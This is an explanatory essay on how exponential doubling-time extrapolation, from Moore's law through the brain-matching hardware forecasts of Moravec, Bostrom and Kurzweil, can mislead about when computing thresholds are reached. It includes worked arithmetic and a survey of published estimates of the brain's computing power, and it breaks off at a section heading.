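# Why exponential extrapolation of computing trends can mislead about when thresholds are reached

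## How a doubling-time forecast works

A doubling-time forecast predicts when an event will happen by extending a trend. The forecaster picks a quantity that has grown exponentially, such as the computing speed that $1,000 buys, decides how much of it the event requires (the threshold), and calculates when the trend will reach that amount (the crossing date). Engineers have used the method since the 1960s to predict how many components would fit on a computer chip, and later writers used it to predict when computers would match the human brain. The calculation takes one line, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the numbers.

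### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. A salary that goes up by $1,000 a year grows linearly; a salary that goes up by 5 percent a year grows exponentially, because each raise is a percentage of a larger sum. The usual way to express the speed of such growth in computing is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. As long as the growth stays exponential, the doubling time stays the same. Something that doubles every two years is 4 times as large after four years, 32 times after ten and about 1,000 times after twenty. In general:

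level after t years = present level × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

Other measures of growth can be converted to doublings. Growth of 49 percent a year means doubling every 1.7 years, and fivefold growth each year means doubling about every five months. A factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, is 3.32 doublings.

On an ordinary graph this kind of growth is hard to read. The early decades lie flat along the bottom and the last few years shoot off the top. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances up the page stand for equal multiples: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Every doubling then has the same height. Since every doubling also takes the same time, exponential growth comes out as a straight line. Taking logarithms to base 2 of the formula above gives the same result:

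log2(level after t years) = log2(present level) + t ÷ doubling time

This is the equation of a straight line, and the steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time.

A bend in the line means the doubling time is changing. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 had bought since 1900, and the curve bent upward. By his account, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. That is faster than exponential growth, so a forecaster has to choose which doubling time to extrapolate.

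### The formula and its three inputs

To find the crossing date, set the future level equal to the threshold and solve for the time:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present level)

The logarithm counts how many doublings separate the present level from the threshold, and the doubling time converts that count into years.

Suppose that a $1,000 computer performs one trillion operations per second, and that some task requires 1,000 trillion. The required speed is 1,000 times higher, which is almost exactly ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). The wait is 20 years if price-performance (the computing speed that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum buys) doubles every two years, and 10 years if it doubles every year. Because the units cancel in the ratio, a forecaster can count operations, transistors or anything else, provided that both figures count the same thing.

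The present level of computing depends on which machines the forecaster counts. In 1998, Moravec judged that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of the human brain's power, and that their successors a decade later would have more than enough. He still put the arrival of humanlike robots in the 2020s, arguing that nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He based his forecast instead on when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000. Starting from $1,000 machines rather than supercomputers moves the crossing date back by well over a decade, even though the threshold is the same.

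The doubling time is an estimate too. In its chart collection *Trends in AI* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It fitted a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, to twelve quarters of sales. Performance per dollar hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then climbed quickly as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years from the same data.

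### What Moore predicted

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Gordon Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components on a chip spreads its cost over more of them, so each becomes cheaper. Past a certain point, though, crowded chips are defective so often that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest at 50 components per chip, and observed that this number had roughly doubled every year. He expected that rate to hold for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975, though he called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain".

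IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, by the chip-manufacturing specialist Chris Mack, describes how Moore made his forecast. Moore plotted five points on a logarithmic scale, from Fairchild's first flat transistor of 1959 to a chip with about 64 components that the company was preparing, and drew a nearly straight line through them. Ten doublings from 64 give 65,536. Moore used the waiting-time formula in reverse, fixing the time and solving for the level.

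The article also contains a slower forecast. Moore expected from his cost curves that the cheapest chip of 1970 would have about 1,000 components, up from 50, which is a doubling about every fourteen months. Ten years at that pace would lead to about 20,000 components in 1975, less than a third of his headline number. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, observes that Moore merged two arguments, one about the cost of making chips and one about the chips that companies had built. The gap would not have troubled Moore, who wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American, he said that the precision of the extrapolation "wasn't even important" to that case.

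Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took the trend apart. Since 1959, he calculated, larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. Together these make 640, while yearly doubling over the same period required about 65,000. He credited the missing factor of roughly 100 to what he called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. That source was nearly dry. The newest memory chips left so little space unused that Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines would have to carry the growth by themselves, and he expected it to slow, by the end of the decade, to about one doubling every two years. (A factor of 640 over sixteen years is a doubling every 21 months, so two years was a fair round number.)

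This is better forecasting than the 1965 article because Moore asked what had produced the trend, found that one of the causes was about to run out, and changed the slope instead of simply extending the line.

### What "Moore's law" has come to mean

The quantity changed even between these two papers. In 1965 Moore counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975, as Tuomi points out, he was counting them on the most complex chip anyone made. Mollick (2006) concludes that there was never a single law, only "a number of different laws that have replaced each other in succession."

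Later users applied the name much more broadly. Tuomi traces its use from the number of components on a chip to the processing power of a chip, then to computing power in general, and finally to the price of computing power. The popular doubling time of 18 months also came later. Moore told Scientific American that he "never said 18 months". The figure may come from a colleague at Intel who combined Moore's two-year doubling with the rise in clock rate, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second. If so, people took a claim about speed and applied it to component counts.

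In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) began his forecast by defining Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. In his first note he conceded that "It is not clear what, exactly, Moore's law says" and pointed to two ambiguities. The doubling time might be Moore's one year, Moore's two years, or whatever the latest data suggest. The quantity that doubles might be the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which Moore had written about, or the chip's speed, which others were using his name for. Bostrom thought the difference between these quantities had hardly mattered up to then, because density and speed had risen together. He proposed to keep the label and apply it to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar (price-performance).

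For years, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and reduced its power use, a regularity that engineers call Dennard scaling. In the early 2000s, as IEEE Spectrum explains, transistors became so small that current leaked through them even when they were off, and engineers could no longer keep cutting the voltage. Clock rates rose in step with Moore's law until about 2005. Since then they have stayed near five billion cycles per second, according to *All-optical computing with beyond 100-GHz clock rates* (Li, Parto and colleagues, 2025), and most later performance gains have come from processors working in parallel.

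Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) treats Moore's law as a statement about the cost of making a transistor. That cost fell roughly as predicted from 2004 to 2012, then began to level off, even though manufacturers kept packing transistors more densely. Moore's law therefore failed around 2005 if it means clock rate and around 2012 if it means cost per transistor, but it held past both dates if it means density.

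The choice of quantity matters just as much in current AI forecasts. Epoch AI tracks several computing quantities that grow at very different rates. One is training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to produce an AI model.

| Quantity | Doubling time (Epoch AI) | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.7 years | 17 years |
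| Combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 4.3 years |

Spending explains most of the difference between the top and bottom rows. Developers' training costs have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year, while each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. A forecaster who uses the short doubling time therefore assumes that budgets will keep growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

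### The brain as a threshold

Moravec, Bostrom and, in a series of popular books, the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the method to the human brain. They estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, and asked when computers would reach that speed. The brain was a natural choice because it is the only object that everybody agrees has human-level intelligence, so the amount of processing it does must be enough. Another reason Moravec focused on speed was that, over thirty years of work on computer vision, programs had moved from following a white line to following a road as the machines running them became about a hundred times faster. He expected the rest of human ability to arrive in the same way.

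### What the forecaster has to assume

The formula is algebraically correct, but using it to predict a calendar date requires four assumptions about the world.

1. The forecaster knows the threshold. Moore could choose a number of components and later count them. Nobody can read a number of operations per second off a brain, and the two estimates that Bostrom considered in 1998 differed by a factor of a thousand.

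2. The doubling time stays constant until the crossing date. Bostrom thought that Moore's law "must fail" sooner or later and trusted it for about fifteen years at most. Its steadiness also had a human cause. Moore described it in 1997 as partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew that they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and spent accordingly, by then some $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development across the industry.

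3. The quantity on the graph is the one that the event depends on. Epoch AI's price-performance series, for example, uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and the speed a buyer gets on real work can be quite different.

4. Reaching the threshold brings the event. Bostrom wrote plainly that superintelligence "requires software as well as hardware" and gave much of his paper to where the software might come from. Moore never needed this assumption in 1965, because the event he was predicting was the number of components itself.

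## Why a hundredfold error seems to cost only a few years

A forecaster's estimate of the brain's computing speed could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Defenders of doubling-time forecasts reply that such an error hardly matters, because it moves the date when computers reach that speed by only a few years. Their arithmetic is right, but the number of years depends on the doubling time, and they assume that the trend will last long enough to make up for the error.

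### The cost of an error, in doublings

Suppose the true threshold is k times higher than the forecaster thought. The waiting-time formula becomes:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(k × threshold ÷ present level)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so k separates from the rest:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present level) + doubling time × log2(k)

The first term is the old forecast and the second is the delay:

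delay = doubling time × log2(k)

For k = 100, the base-2 logarithm is 6.64. When computers reach the level the forecaster named, they have 1 percent of the speed they need, so 6.64 more doublings are required. The delay doesn't depend on the threshold or the present level of computing. A forecaster can therefore calculate the delay from a hundredfold error without knowing how much computing a brain does, which is a large part of the argument's appeal.

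A hundredfold error would add far more time if growth were linear. If computers gained a fixed number of operations per second each year, raising the threshold a hundredfold would lengthen a nine-year wait to about 900 years. With a doubling every 18 months, the wait would grow to only nineteen years.

| Threshold too low by a factor of | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months | Every 48 months |
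|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years | 26.6 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 14.9 years | 19.9 years | 39.9 years |

Whether a delay counts as short depends on how quickly computing doubles and how long the original wait was. A hundredfold error adds less than seven years if computing doubles every year, and about 27 years if it doubles every four years. Ten extra years make little difference to a forecast for the next century, but they more than double a wait of nine years.

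The same relation can be written as a division. A doubling time of 18 months is a growth rate of two thirds of a doubling per year, so:

error in the date (years) = error in the threshold (doublings) ÷ growth rate (doublings per year)

If the true threshold is a hundred times lower than the forecaster thought, log2(k) is −6.64, and the crossing date comes earlier by as many years as a threshold a hundred times higher would delay it. A forecaster who expects a doubling every 18 months and might be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way should therefore give a range of twenty years.

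### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom began with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. He considered two thresholds, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and two doubling times, 12 and 18 months. The lower threshold is 67 times the starting speed, or 6.06 doublings away, and the upper one is 67,000 times, or 16.02 doublings.

| Threshold (operations per second) | Doubling time | Wait | Date from the formula | Date Bostrom printed |
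|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 12 months | 6.1 years | 2004 | 2004 |
| 10¹⁴ | 18 months | 9.1 years | 2007 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 12 months | 16.0 years | 2014 | 2015 |
| 10¹⁷ | 18 months | 24.0 years | 2022 | 2024 |

Three of the four printed dates are a year or two later than the formula gives. Bostrom does not explain the difference, but rounding the starting speed down to 10¹² would account for most of it. The difference is small compared with the twenty years between his earliest and latest dates.

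The forecast for the lower threshold came true. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That amounts to 7.4 doublings in a little under eight years, or one about every 12.6 months, which is close to the faster of his two rates.

These dates are for the world's best supercomputer. He thought it might take up to another decade before people working on general AI could use a machine that fast. At 18 months per doubling, a hundredfold error in the estimate for the brain would also shift the dates by about a decade.

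Bostrom made the reassuring argument himself in a note on how finely a simulation must divide time. His upper threshold assumed steps of ten milliseconds. Steps of one millisecond would take ten times as much computing, and he wrote that this would "merely add three to five years" to his upper dates. This matches the formula, since a tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, which take 3.3 years at the faster rate and 5.0 at the slower.

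### The Blue Brain revision

In May 2005, IBM and the Swiss institute EPFL launched Blue Brain, a project to simulate a column of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) in fine biological detail. The column had 10,000 neurons, and the simulation was to run on a computer performing 22.8 trillion operations per second. Bostrom scaled this up to a whole brain and raised his upper threshold to about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 200 times his 1997 figure.

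A factor of 200 is 7.64 doublings, which take 7.6 years if computing power doubles every 12 months and 11.5 years if it doubles every 18. This delay moves Bostrom's date for the faster rate from 2015 to about 2022 or 2023, and his date for the slower rate from 2024 to about 2035. He had concluded that the hardware for human-level AI would probably exist by the end of the first quarter of the century. At the slower rate, a computer able to run the detailed simulation would arrive about ten years after that.

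The scaling is also uncertain because it depends on the number of neurons assumed. Blue Brain's computer had about 2.3 billion operations per second for each neuron, so a total of 2 × 10¹⁹ corresponds to roughly ten billion neurons. In 1997 Bostrom had put the number in the brain at a hundred billion, which raises the total to 2 × 10²⁰ and changes the two upper dates to 2026 and 2040.

Bostrom did not offer the new number as his best guess. He wrote that a successful Blue Brain would give hard evidence of an upper bound, and he thought that research on hearing supported the lower figure of 10¹⁴. But his thresholds now ranged from 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁹, a factor of 200,000. That is 17.6 doublings, or between 18 and 26 years. Each tenfold correction had added only three to five years, but the range now spanned more than five of them. The next section covers how people arrive at such different estimates.

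### Kurzweil's replies to critics

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He defended the forecast by arguing that estimates higher or lower by orders of magnitude "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years."

His forecast already used some of that margin for error. From 2000 onward, his curve assumes that computers will mostly run neural-network calculations, which he judged at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that a factor of 100 shifts the date by about six years, so without that assumption, his 2023 date would be closer to 2029.

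Kurzweil (2005) gives the longest version of this argument in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he considers what would happen if his estimate of the brain's capacity were a thousand, a million or a billion times too low. He first estimates how long the error would delay the Singularity, his name for a trillionfold expansion of human intelligence through merging with machines, which he dates to 2045. Then, replying to critics, he estimates how long it would delay computers in reaching the capacity of a brain.

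| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Kurzweil: delay to the Singularity | Kurzweil: delay to brain capacity | Constant doubling every 12 months | Constant doubling every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 8 years | 9 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| One million | 15 years | 17 years | 20 years | 34 years |
| One billion | 21 years | 24 years | 30 years | 51 years |

Kurzweil explains in an endnote why his delays are shorter than a constant yearly doubling would give. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which would be ten years at the 2005 rate, but he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking and so estimated eight. If growth accelerates like this, a given increase takes less time the later it happens. That may be why the delays are shorter for the Singularity, the more distant event. The growth formula in Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives similar delays of 8.5,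 16 and 23 years for brain capacity.

So the logarithm explains only part of why large errors seem to matter so little. It turns a factor of a billion into thirty doublings, which accelerating growth then fits into 21 or 24 years. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of a 1.7-year doubling time for the price-performance of AI chips since 2023. At that rate, a billionfold error shifts the date by half a century.

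Kurzweil gave his second set of delays in response to the proposal by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff that microtubules, fine structures inside neurons, perform quantum computing. Kurzweil doubted it, but argued that even if microtubules made each neuron a thousand times more complex, computers would reach the brain's capacity only about nine years later.

This argument works against an objection that multiplies the required computation by a fixed factor, and it is not clear that Penrose's does. As Kurzweil explains elsewhere in the book, the power of a quantum computer grows exponentially with its number of qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits). Suppose that an ordinary computer needed 2ⁿ times as many operations to imitate a brain that used n qubits. The delay would then be n doubling times, because the logarithm cancels the exponent. A thousand qubits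 would mean a delay of a thousand years, even if computing power doubled every year. Kurzweil has a better reply to Penrose, which doesn't depend on the logarithm: if brains can do quantum computing, engineers can build machines that do it too.

The logarithm also limits how much a large gain in computing brings the date forward. Kurzweil expected personal computers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. He thought chips designed for a single task could improve price-performance a thousandfold, but calculated that this would bring the date forward by only about eight years. Idle computers on the Internet might contribute another factor of 100 to 1,000. Taken at face value, the two gains together would bring the date forward by well over ten years, but Kurzweil claimed five and settled on about 2020.

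### Moravec's rising estimate

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his forecasts changed over thirty years, during which his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold. His account is a rare record of how an error of that size affected a real forecast.

In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he saw that nobody would pay for this and hoped instead for a supercomputer in about twenty years. In the mid-1980s he based his estimate on the retina, raised it to 10¹³, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled up from the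 retina by volume rather than by number of neurons. This raised the estimate to 10¹⁴, which he expected a $1,000 machine to reach by about 2030.

The date hardly moved in the last revision, but this supports the argument less than it seems to. The requirement rose a hundredfold, because the threshold rose tenfold and the new machine also had to cost a tenth as much. At 18 months per doubling, that should have added ten years. Moravec explains that data from the 1990s showed the cost of computing falling faster than before, which happened to offset the higher requirement. If the new data had shown a slowdown, both corrections would have pushed the date back.

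The whole history can go through the formula as well. Take "a few billion dollars" to mean three billion. Between his first plan and his last, the operations per second that each dollar had to buy went up by a factor of about 300 million, or 28 doublings. The date slipped from about 1984 to about 2030. That is 46 years for 28 doublings, or about 20 months each, which is a reasonable figure for the period. (His chart of 1974 had the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold per decade, a halving every 18 months.)

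The higher estimate of the brain accounts for 6.6 of those doublings, or about eleven years. The other thirty-five years come from the budget, which fell from billions of dollars to a thousand. The hundredfold error therefore delayed the forecast date by about as much as the argument predicts, and the smaller budget delayed it by three times as much. This only compares one forecast with another, so it cannot show that 2030 was the right date.

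### The extra doublings come last

When a forecaster sets the threshold too low, all the additional doublings fall after the original crossing date, in the most distant part of the trend, where there is least reason to rely on it. The delay formula nevertheless uses the same doubling time for them as for a doubling next year.

Bostrom trusted Moore's law for fifteen years, up to 2012. He thought computers might well go on doubling in speed after that, but nobody could cite Moore's law to show that they would. For later dates, a forecaster would have to study what was physically feasible and accept more uncertainty. He added that even a good study of that kind would not reveal when anything would happen.

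Both of his upper dates, 2015 and 2024, lie beyond that limit. By the end of 2012, supercomputers doubling in speed every 12 months would have reached about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, half the upper threshold. With a doubling every 18 months, they would have reached 1.5 × 10¹⁵, less than a sixtieth of that threshold. At the slower rate, six of the sixteen doublings had to occur in the period for which Bostrom thought the trend was weak evidence.

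The same calculation gives the largest error in the threshold that would still keep the crossing date within the fifteen years for which the trend was trusted. At the slower rate, computers in 2012 would have been 15 times faster than the lower threshold of 10¹⁴, so the true requirement could have been up to 15 times higher and still been met in time. If it was a hundred times higher, the crossing date was 2017, five years past the limit. At the faster rate, the requirement could have been nearly 500 times higher. Bostrom could therefore dismiss a hundredfold error only if the faster of his two doubling rates was right.

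In his conclusion, Bostrom wrote that there was "no direct reason to suppose" that Moore's law would fail after fifteen years, and he judged it likely that the hardware would arrive by 2025. Having no reason to expect failure is weaker support than having a reason to expect success, and the date of 2024 needs a reason to expect success. Bostrom did offer some. Engineers were working on finer lithography, chips with more layers and new materials, and he thought that anyone who could simulate a brain neuron by neuron would also find shortcuts that lowered the threshold. A forecaster has to judge these engineering and neuroscience arguments one by one. The delay formula can be used to calculate how many more doublings an error requires, but it is not evidence that engineers will achieve them.

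## How much computing a brain is worth

Every estimate of the brain's computing capacity is calculated from other measurements, and forecasters have mostly used two methods. In the first, they take a small part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, find how much computing the job takes, and scale up to the whole brain. In the second, they count the signals that pass between neurons and assign each signal a number of operations. Both methods involve multiplying several rough figures, which also multiplies their errors.

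### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because physiologists understood its job and robot-vision programs did something similar. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. His calculation has four steps:

1. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
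2. A million detections, one for each fibre, take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The estimate depends most on the last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec scaled by volume, but his article also puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neuron count would have given 10¹². By using volume, he assumed that the average neuron in the brain does a hundred times as much computing as one in the retina. That may be right, but at 18 months per doubling, the choice shifts the predicted date by ten years.

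Moravec used chess to check his estimate that the brain is equivalent to a computer of 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special-purpose chips that processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched.

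This check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. If a brain were worth 10¹⁶ instructions per second, Kasparov would have been using about one part in 3,000 of it, which is just as believable, since the brain did not evolve to play chess. Moravec put a person's speed at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS. That is less than one part in 10¹⁴ of his estimate for the brain, so the efficiency of brains at tasks they did not evolve for can evidently be almost anything.

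It is also doubtful that 100 instructions cover everything the retina does. Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the million output cells. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes neural networks that predict how such cells fire in response to natural images. These networks use roughly ten million or more floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) per second (FLOP/s) for each cell, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gives these models little weight, and a network trained to imitate a cell may well use more computation than the cell's job requires.

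Bostrom suspected that scaling up from the retina would overstate the computing needed. Evolution has presumably optimised edge detection more thoroughly than abstract thought, so the cortex should, if anything, be more redundant than the retina.

Estimates based on other parts of the brain are similar. Kurzweil derived 10¹⁴ calculations per second from a model of how people locate sounds, and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum. The agreement is encouraging, but all these estimates rest on the untested assumption that a program that does the recognisable part of a tissue's job does the whole job.

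### Counting signals at synapses

Bostrom's upper threshold of 10¹⁷ came from the second method. A neuron fires by sending a short electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. He multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each, the signals each synapse carries per second and the bits in each signal. The factors he printed multiply to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded down.

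| Factor | Bostrom | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | about 10¹¹ |
| Synapses per neuron | 5,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Operations per signal | 5 (one per bit) | 1 to 100 |
| Product | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

Only the first factor is well known. One careful count found 86 billion neurons, give or take eight billion. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

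The firing rate was Bostrom's largest error. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain does not have enough energy to run them all at that speed. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 study by Lennie, who calculated how much energy a spike uses. If neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 per second they would use more than the whole body. Lennie estimated that the cortex averages 0.16 spikes per second. Older recordings gave higher rates partly because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

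Replacing 100 with a rate between 0.1 and 1 lowers Bostrom's product to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵. If computing power doubles every 18 months, this makes his upper dates ten to fifteen years earlier. He had written in a note that his values seemed "too high rather than too low".

The last factor is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what a spike does as well as how often it arrives. Bostrom counted one operation for each bit, but the information in a signal is not the same as the work of responding to it. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. A model that follows the rise and fall of the current over the next 20 milliseconds takes about 40 operations. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to cover other complications.

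In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gives two figures for the computing needed to reproduce a brain. Reproducing the function of every region would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which is the figure his forecasts use. Reproducing the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹, the product of 10¹¹ neurons, 10³ connections per neuron, 10² transactions per second and 10³ calculations per transaction. Without the last factor, the product is 10¹⁶.

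The many published estimates of this kind range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith points out that they differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use. Because they are all variations on one calculation, they are all wrong if a spike is the wrong thing to count.

### Carlsmith's study

Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote his report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than thirty experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. This is easier to estimate than the minimum needed. If the only bridge over a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, though a better engineer might use half as many. His estimate excludes the much larger amount of computing needed to train such software.

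Carlsmith compared four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computing needed to model the brain's signalling, as in the table above, and the functional method scales up an estimate for one part of the brain, as Moravec did. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts allow only about 10²² erasures per second. The communication method, which he discussed only briefly, compares the traffic between neurons with the traffic inside computers.

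He trusted the mechanistic method most. Besides the signals at synapses, a model has to compute when each neuron fires. A very simple rule takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, while the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of the currents across a neuron's membrane, take about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, this again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He expected learning to fit within the same range and thought chemical signals, non-neuronal cells and other mechanisms would probably not add much.

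Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He presented these as personal degrees of confidence on a question on which neuroscientists have not reached a consensus. He also warned that the way he chose which experts to speak to may have skewed the group towards low figures.

One of his examples shows how far off the mechanistic method could be. A neural network that accurately reproduces a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten thousand times the top of his range.

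The other example applies the method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴. Although the transistor count and clock speed are both correct, the estimate is 200,000 times too high, which amounts to an error of 26 years if computing power doubles every 18 months.

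### The spread of published estimates

The research group AI Impacts has collected other people's estimates of the brain's computing power and published two different ranges. *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) puts the brain between about 3 × 10¹³ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a spread of 11.5 orders of magnitude. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, updated more recently, gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, or 16 orders of magnitude.

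| Range | Operations per second | Doublings | Years at 18 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 10 | 15 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | 10 | 15 |
| Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 13 | 20 |
| AI Impacts, narrower range | 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ | 38 | 57 |
| AI Impacts, wider range | 10¹² to 10²⁸ | 53 | 80 |

In AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) wrote that the date when such hardware becomes affordable lies somewhere in a "half-century long haze".

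However, a collection of estimates is not a confidence interval. AI Impacts had not reviewed the figures in detail and found some of them not credible on their face. Much of the spread also comes from people answering different questions. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain into software), Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of each cell's electrical behaviour, 10²⁵ for one that includes the cell's chemistry, and 10⁴³ for one that simulates single molecules.

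A machine that does a person's job may not need any of this detail, but copying a person may require a good deal of it, and then the estimated dates spread out. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing. Simulating cell chemistry instead of spiking neurons moved their date from 2042 to 2087 when they extrapolated from commodity computers, and from 2019 to 2044 when they extrapolated from supercomputers.

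Carlsmith's range is therefore the fairer one to use when estimating the computing needed to do a person's job. It extends a hundredfold to either side of 10¹⁵, so a forecaster who accepts it may put the likely error at about ten years each way. But Carlsmith left a chance of up to one in ten that even 10²¹ would be too little. That threshold is a million times higher than 10¹⁵, which means a delay of thirty years.

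Recent work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same number, raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁶ because the brain is unusually efficient, and allows for a hundredfold error either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and calls it "a deliberately rough yardstick". Two of these three figures derive from Carlsmith's report, so their closeness is weak evidence of a consensus.

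*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives higher, more independent estimates. It models the brain as computer hardware and gets 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one calculation and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by another. The highest figure is nearly thirteen doublings above Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, or about nineteen years at 18 months per doubling.

According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), large clusters of graphics chips have simulated networks approaching the size of a human brain, and a single chip can simulate an insect's entire nervous system. The cluster simulations use simplified neurons, and researchers lack the measurements to connect them as they are connected in a real brain. Running such a simulation shows that a computer can update that many simple units, but it is still unknown whether those units could do what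 a brain does.

### Memory, communication and detail

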